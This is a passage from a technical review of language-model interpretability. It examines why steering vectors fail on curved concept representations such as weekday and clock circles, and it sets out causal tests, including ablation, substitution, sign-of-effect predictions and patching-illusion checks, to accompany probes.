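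The study's nonlinear methods do not show whether curvature contributes to the steering failure. Nonlinear probes classified the errors no better than linear ones, but they would gain little even on a half circle, which a linear probe already decodes almost perfectly. A small neural network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it could have done so by following a curve, by learning which inputs to leave alone, or by learning to avoid the directions that other computations depend on.

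If the target concept is entangled with others, steering it should damage unrelated abilities more than random steps of the same size do. Pushing the activation off the concept's curve can also damage the output, so the comparison should include steering along the curve. If the damage disappears when the activation stays on the curve, entanglement was probably not the main cause.

### Linear concepts with uneven effects

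The same vector can help on one prompt and backfire on another even if every concept has a fixed direction. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, start from the fact that a model with more concepts than dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles. If h is the activation for a prompt and h_c the activation for a version that expresses the target concept, they write the difference as

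h_c − h = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + α_n a_n

where each a is a fixed concept direction and each α is the amount by which that concept changes. This difference forms the axis of an imagined cylinder around the prompt. A steering vector averaged over many prompts points partly along the axis and partly sideways. The sideways part mixes the target with other concepts, so it may promote the target in one prompt and suppress it in another. Many combinations of the α values give the same axis, and so the axis alone does not reveal which will happen.

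The evidence for the cylinder is limited. Across 100 concepts, prompts with similar difference vectors did not need similar steering strengths for the concept to appear (correlation −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but a noisy measure of steering strength would give the same result. In another experiment, shrinking the sideways part of the vector delayed both the appearance of the concept and the breakdown of the text. But this also shortened the whole vector, which alone could have caused both delays.

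Shafran and Geva give better evidence that a direction's effect depends on the prompt. For a small push, they show that the change in the probability of words expressing a concept is the product of three factors:

- capacity, or how much the push changes the output at all
- responsiveness, which is low if the concept's words are already very unlikely or almost certain
- alignment, or how well the change in the output matches the concept's words.

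One experiment pushed activations towards "green" in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final token had over three times the capacity of earlier tokens, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven tokens earlier. The predicted effect on the answer was therefore 3.2 times larger at "green". Across 16,000 passages of web text, low capacity reduced the average effect of steering by 84 per cent, low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent, and low alignment could reverse it. So a steering effect that changes sign between prompts is not enough to establish curvature.

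Disagreement among the vectors used to build a steering vector is equally ambiguous. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. It suggests that when they do not, a constant vector approximates the behaviour poorly. On the weekday circle, the next-day vectors disagree so much that they cancel, but overlapping linear concepts can also scatter the vectors. Comparing vectors that start from the same concept value can help separate the two explanations. On a curve, these vectors should agree, and their direction should turn steadily as the starting value changes. Overlapping concepts can make them disagree.

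### What curvature predicts

If γ(z) is the point on the curve for value z, and γ′(z) is its derivative, adding a small fixed vector v should change the concept value by about

Δz = v · γ′(z) / ‖γ′(z)‖²

On an evenly spaced straight line, this is the same for every starting value. On the weekday circle, it is proportional to sin(ψ − θ), where ψ is the angle of the vector and θ the angle of the starting day. A small push in the direction from Monday to Tuesday should therefore have these relative effects, with positive numbers meaning a later day:

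| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.62 | −1.00 | −0.62 | 0.22 |

A researcher can write down this pattern before steering and repeat the test with the six other next-day vectors, for 49 predictions in total. Reversing a vector should reverse every sign.

The sign of a steering effect is better evidence than its size. Gupta and colleagues found that equal steps around the weekday ring have unequal effects, so the size can depend on the starting position even when the activation follows the curve. Low responsiveness can also hide an effect. To separate the curve from the influence of the prompt, the experiment should vary the starting day in otherwise identical sentences, then vary the sentences while keeping the day the same. If curvature is the cause, most of the variation in sign should come from the day.

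The other half of the test substitutes the target's point on the curve by adding γ(z₂) − γ(z) to the activation, where z₂ is the target value. This should work from every starting value. If it does, the model uses the curve's subspace at that layer and token, which rules out an unused variable as the reason the fixed vector failed. Substitution alone does not show curvature, because it would also work on a straight line. Engels and colleagues' weekday interventions passed a version of this half of the test but did not include a fixed vector for comparison.

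If neither the fixed vector nor the substitution works, something besides curvature is contributing to the failure, though the concept may still lie on a curve. The researcher can then replace the whole activation. If that works, the model relies on something outside the fitted curve. If it doesn't, the next step is to try another layer or token.

None of the studies discussed so far has applied one fixed vector to every starting value of a curved concept and compared the results with those expected from the curve. The table lists what such a comparison would have to rule out.

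| Cause | Predicted result | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights on ignored directions | The probe reads well, but moving along its weights does little | Refit with a stronger penalty or fewer directions, then steer again |
| Reading vector used for writing | The target may respond, with side effects on unrelated outputs | Add the difference between centroids instead |
| Variable unused at that site | Even replacing the whole activation has no effect | Repeat at other layers and tokens |
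| Entanglement | Behaviour changes, but other abilities suffer | Compare the damage with that from random directions |
| Overlapping linear concepts | The effect varies between prompts with the same starting value | Keep the value fixed and vary the wording |
| Curvature | The effect changes sign with the starting value as the curve predicts | Try one vector from every value, then substitute points on the curve |

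### Which studies measured curvature?

The studies of birth years, causal directions, wagers, truth probes, medical errors and overlapping concepts show that steering can fail for reasons other than curvature. They did not measure the curvature of any concept, so they cannot show that their concepts are straight. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* derives a curved geometry from the model's output probabilities, without fitting a curve to a concept's values.

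Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances between activations with distances along the curve of output probabilities. Distances along the fitted activation curve matched the output distances closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances matched less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters, and 0.36 for ages. The high figures for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they seem, because distances along both curves add up from one value to the next and so would correlate strongly for any two curves with the same order and fairly even spacing. The low straight-line figures show that the centroids do not lie evenly along a line, but centroids that are all about equally far apart in many dimensions would also give low figures.

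Raval and colleagues measured curvature for power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility. They trained neural networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and rebuild them, then found the shortest path between pairs of activations along the learned surface. They divided the length of this path by a straight-line distance. The ratio often differed from one, which they took as evidence against a flat representation. However, they measured the path in the space of rebuilt activations and the straight line in the compressed coordinates. If rebuilding tripled every length, a flat surface would have a ratio of three. Using the straight-line distance between the rebuilt activations would remove this problem.

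## Which causal tests should accompany a probe?

Six interventions, done in order, can help show whether a model uses the subspace a probe found and whether the shape of the curve matters. In each one, the researcher should measure the model's answers or actions, never the probe's output.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found this difference in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. A linear probe predicted how much of a task remained with an R² of 0.95. They then moved the activation along the probe's weights until the probe's prediction advanced by a fifth of the task. But probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task.

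Their study also tested whether the probe responds to the instruction, a check worth making before any intervention. If a probe doesn't respond to an input that the concept depends on, intervening on what it reads tests the wrong variable. When they changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same, the probe's reading barely moved, although the robot had made no progress with the apple, so the probe was probably reading the images alone. Training a probe on such altered instructions, at a later layer, made it respond to them but lowered its R² to 0.33.

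### Six tests in order

The researcher first fits a curve γ(z) through the centroids, then fixes the layer, token position and steering strength before looking at the test prompts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) took this precaution when looking for the carry digit in four-digit addition, training a subspace swap and freezing it before trying it on new problems. The swap produced the expected answer in only 1.6 and 12.5 per cent of cases in two versions of the model. It also worked poorly on the tuning problems, at 3.1 and 9.4 per cent, so the low scores on new problems do not point to overfitting.

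1. Ablate the probed subspace by setting that part of the activation to its average. Measure accuracy on the task and the loss on unrelated text. The usual control is a random subspace of equal dimension, but in a space of 4,000 dimensions a random plane holds only about 0.05 per cent of the variance on average. Removing it hardly changes the activation. A stricter control removes a plane with as much variance as the probed one but no information about the concept. If only the probed subspace matters, and only for the task, the model needs something in it. If accuracy stays the same, the model can do without the subspace at this site.

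2. Substitute another value by adding γ(z₂) − γ(z₁), where z₁ is the current value and z₂ the new one. Measure how often the model gives the answer that z₂ requires. Compare this with replacing the whole activation, and with a curve on which the values are in random order. Success means that the displacement carries most of what the model needs to tell the values apart. If only the whole activation works, the model relies on something the curve leaves out. If neither works, the researcher should try another layer or token.

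3. Add one short, fixed vector from every starting value and measure whether the answer moves up or down the scale. A straight line predicts the same direction from every value, while a closed loop predicts reversals at particular values. Varying the wording for each starting value controls for effects of the prompt. Reversals in the predicted places are good evidence that curvature limits the vector. If the vector moves every value the same way, there is no need to follow a curve. An irregular pattern suggests one of the rival causes.

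4. Compare a straight path with the curved one. Both need the same endpoints and number of steps, and both must leave the rest of the activation alone. Measure which answers appear, in what order, and how much probability goes to answers that are not values of the concept. As a control, join neighbouring centroids with short straight segments. If the curve beats the single straight line but not the segments, passing through the intermediate values helps, but there is no evidence that smoothness does. If all three paths work equally well, the simplest will do.

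5. Take steps of equal length at right angles to the subspace, some in random directions and some in directions along which ordinary activations vary a lot. Measure the same answers as before, with the steps inside the subspace for comparison. If the outside steps do little, the earlier effects were not just the result of disturbing the activation. If an outside direction controls the concept better, the probe has found a readable trace of something the model represents elsewhere, as with the time of day on the weekday ring.

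6. Repeat the tests at earlier layers, refitting the curve at each, and on another task, keeping the curve as it is. Whole-activation patching is again the control, because it shows whether the concept matters at the new site at all. Success at an early layer makes it less likely that the intervention is simply selecting an output word. Success on a second task suggests that both tasks share the representation. Failure restricts the conclusion to the layer and task where the tests worked.

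Appapogu and colleagues propose that a concept's representation should ideally be complete, containing all the information about the concept, and exclusive, containing nothing else. Ablation and substitution help test whether the representation contains all the information about the concept that the model uses, while the loss on unrelated text helps test whether it is exclusive.

### The procedure on a clock

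In this invented example, a model completes prompts such as "It is 4 o'clock. In three hours it will be" correctly 92 per cent of the time. A circular probe at layer 8, applied at the token that names the hour, places the twelve hours on a ring with an R² of 0.97.

| Test and measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation: correct answers | 34% | Random plane 92%; plane of equal variance 89% |
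| Substitution: answers that fit the new hour | 76% | Whole activation 85%; hours in random order 9% |
| Fixed vectors: movements in the predicted direction | 129 of 144 | 72 if every vector moved every hour later |
| Path from 12 to 5: steps that give 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 78% on the curve | Straight line 45%; short segments 77% |
| Steps outside the plane: changed answers | 4% | Equal steps inside the plane 71% |
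| Substitution at layer 4 | 70% | Whole activation 84% |
| Substitution when comparing two hours | 19% | Whole activation 80% |

Ablation shows that the model needs the plane, because removing another plane with the same variance does little harm. But the model still gets 34 per cent right after ablation, compared with 8 per cent for guessing among twelve hours, so it must have another source for the hour, perhaps at a later token. Substitution shows that the position on the ring is enough to set the starting hour in most prompts.

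The researcher can work out in advance how a fixed vector should change each answer. If 12 o'clock is at 0 degrees and each hour adds 30, the vector from 12 to 1 points at 105 degrees. A short push in that direction should make the answer later when the starting hour is 10, 11, 12, 1, 2 or 3, and earlier when it is between 4 and 9. The twelve next-hour vectors and twelve starting hours give 144 predictions, half of them for a later answer and half for an earlier one. With 129 correct, curvature explains the results much better than a vector that is weak everywhere.

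The path results also match the geometry. On an ideal circle, the nearest hour is one of the four between 12 and 5 for 46 per cent of the straight line and 80 per cent of the arc. The short segments do as well as the arc, so a researcher who needs to pass through the hours can use either.

The comparison task asks which of two hours is earlier. Replacing the whole activation usually changes the answer as expected, but moving the activation along the ring usually does not. For comparisons, then, the model relies mainly on information outside the ring's plane. It would therefore be wrong to call the ring the model's representation of the hour without naming the task. None of the results shows that the model adds hours by rotating the ring, since it could instead read a number from the ring and add that.

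### What ablation leaves behind

Ablating a subspace can have little effect even if the model normally uses it, because another copy of the information may take over. The copy may be at another token or layer, or come into use only after the ablation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions earlier work in which normally inactive components took over when a researcher ablated another component. Ablating several layers and tokens at once removes more copies but disturbs the model more.

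Information can also survive in the same activation. Suppose the clock's curve has ripples, so that an hour at angle θ has the coordinates

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)

Removing the first two coordinates removes the circle the probe found. The other four have no correlation with cos θ or sin θ, so a new linear probe for the circle would score zero. Yet

cos θ = cos 3θ cos 2θ + sin 3θ sin 2θ

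and a similar formula gives sin θ. Any later layer that can multiply coordinates can recover the hour exactly.

Such traces occur in practice. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained image models to classify birds without relying on the background. When they used linear erasure to remove the background, information about it could remain in how the other coordinates varied together. A quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of coordinates, recovered this information.

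Two methods from 2026 try to remove nonlinear traces as well. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) train a small neural network as a probe for the concept, then find the direction in which moving each activation would change the probe's reading. They keep only the part of this direction along which nearby natural activations also vary, move the activation a short step, and repeat. They retrain the probe every eight rounds because removing the easiest signal can expose another. Across 119 text and image settings, adding these steps to earlier methods left less of the concept for a new probe to read, with little harm to other concepts. But they measured both results with probes. A causal test would require putting the edited activations back into the model and measuring its answers.

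Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to remove the concept from an activation and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the encoder's output and the concept value. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the encoder's output is statistically independent of the concept, no probe can recover the concept from that output, and everything else in the activation is preserved. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, and real training only approximates perfect rebuilding and an independent output. Clock hours would violate the assumption, because a text about breakfast is more likely to mention 8 o'clock than 3 o'clock. Removing every clue to the hour would therefore also remove information about breakfast. The decoder can also take a new concept value, which gives a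 nonlinear form of substitution.

For an ordered concept, a simpler alternative to erasure is to set every activation to the same hour by adding γ(12) − γ(z). Average ablation moves the activation to the centre of the ring, where ordinary inputs may never put it, so accuracy could drop because of the unusual position rather than the missing hour. Resetting every activation to 12 keeps it on the curve and allows a more specific prediction, that the model should answer every question as if the starting hour were 12.

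### Patches that work through unused pathways

Substitution has the opposite weakness, since it can succeed in a subspace that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 in prompts about the afternoon and −1 in prompts about the morning, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the output, but it is zero for all ordinary inputs. Now take the direction halfway between the two coordinates:

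v = (1, 1)/√2

Patching an afternoon prompt into a morning prompt along v moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes as if the model had read the time of day from v. But the first coordinate only supplied a difference between the prompts, which the patch used to move the second coordinate from 0 to 1. Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues report a case of this in GPT-2. Each prompt names two people, then repeats one name as the giver of a present or a drink, and GPT-2 has to name the other person as the receiver. They trained a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. Patching along it shifted the model's scores towards the other name. To test for the illusion, they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore and patched along the rest. If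 the effect mostly disappears, they conclude that the patch depended on the removed part. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, and further tests of the mechanism supported a direction they found there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that real representations can fail this test. Ordinary activations often vary partly in directions that the next layer's weights map to zero, so a faithful direction can also have a component that those weights map to zero. They give the example of a network with three hidden units that copies its input. Patching the unit that carries the signal has the full effect, but patching along only the remaining component of its direction has 20 per cent of that effect.

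That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is less than one. If we rescale the vector to length one, patching along it has the full effect. The same is true of the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, because the network has one output and its weights read only one direction. We therefore cannot tell from this example whether the diagnosis distinguishes real directions from illusory ones.

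Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. In the MLP layers, the patches produced the expected name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 solved the task 91.6 per cent of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The patches changed the scores but usually not the answer, which is a reason to report both scores and answers. The underlying algebra is correct, and they dispute only whether "illusion" is the right word for it. A normally inactive pathway is a serious problem for the claim that the model ordinarily computes with the patched subspace, but not if the goal is only to control the output.

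Average differences can have the same effect as trained directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network in which ordinary inputs from class A activate one of two hidden units. Adding the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B made the network classify both as A, but one was classified as A only because the change activated a third unit, which no ordinary input activates. In an extended version of the network, adding the same difference produced class A in some contexts and an unrelated class in others. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in other contexts.

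Patching one coordinate of a circle at a time is risky because the result can fall off the circle. On a clock face, for example, combining the cosine of 12 o'clock with the sine of 3 o'clock gives the point (1, 1), which is 1.41 radii from the centre, in the direction halfway between 1 and 2 o'clock. A patch to a circular concept therefore needs to change both coordinates together.

For a curve, it is useful to run the substitution twice, once with the full difference between centroids and once with only its projection onto the probed subspace. In the morning and afternoon example, the full difference is (2, 0). Adding it moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the output correctly stays the same. Projecting the difference onto v gives (1, 1) and recreates the illusion. If only the projected version works, a dormant pathway is a likely cause. A drawback of the full difference is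 that it also includes anything else that varies with the concept.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more general objection to causal tests. They consider interventions in which an invertible map first re-expresses the activation in new coordinates. The researcher replaces some of these with the coordinates from another input, then applies the inverse map to get an activation back. In distributed alignment search the map is linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if it can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to every network, under five assumptions:

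- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could list them in a sequence. This is true of texts.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

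The proof constructs the map by giving each activation that an input can produce its own number in every coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the whole input. This is possible because inputs can produce only countably many activations, while a coordinate can take uncountably many real values.

Suppose the algorithm has a variable for the starting hour, and the researcher assigns one coordinate to it. The original prompt asks what time it is three hours after 4 o'clock, and the researcher replaces the coordinate with the one from a prompt about 9 o'clock. No input produces this mixture of coordinates, so the inverse map can send it anywhere. The mixture identifies both prompts, which determines the algorithm's answer, 12. The inverse map sends the mixture to an unused activation that makes the network answer "12". There are uncountably many such activations, so one is always available.

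The match is perfect because the map itself does the arithmetic. The same construction would give a perfect score whether the hypothesis was that the model rotates around a circle or that it adds ordinary numbers, so the score can't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues found that training often produces one. In one experiment, they trained small networks to solve a logic problem with one of two known algorithms. With linear maps, the algorithm a network had been trained to use matched perfectly, while the other matched in only about 65 or 75 per cent of interventions, depending on the network. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm the network had been trained to use.

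They also ran the task with two names on language models of up to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. Such models break the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem does not apply.

### Limiting the map

The theorem requires a map that can be adjusted to fit the network's outputs. A curve fitted through centroids before any intervention can't be adjusted this way, because once the researcher has fixed γ and the steering strength, nothing is left to tune to match activations to the answers they produce. If the curve is wrong, the substitution can therefore fail.

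Circles often don't require a nonlinear map, because a linear map can separate the circle's plane from the rest of the activation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. The objection becomes serious when a concept has no low-dimensional subspace of its own, for example because its curve shares dimensions with another concept's.

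If a nonlinear map is necessary, its complexity needs a limit. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes choosing families of probes that stay the same when a researcher shifts, rotates or stretches the activation space. Quadratic functions meet this criterion because a quadratic in the old coordinates is still a quadratic in the new ones. Cubics and higher-degree polynomials also meet it, so researchers can't use the criterion to decide how much flexibility is too much. They can report accuracy at each level of complexity and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the result is not evidence of what the model has learned.

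Testing on new values is a stronger safeguard than testing on new sentences. Sutter and colleagues' maps for the untrained models worked on held-out sentences, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in training. When they used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on an untrained model with 410 million parameters but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The equivalent test for the clock is to fit the curve without 5 o'clock, predict where 5 o'clock should lie, and substitute that point. Testing on a new task is stricter still, because having learned the answers to addition questions should not help a map produce the right answers to questions about opening times.

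Even if a network and an algorithm agree exactly on new values, this does not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this is true even when the two agree under every matched intervention. To claim that the hour is represented in a particular plane at layer 8, a researcher also needs to show that equally large changes elsewhere in the same activation do not have the same effect.
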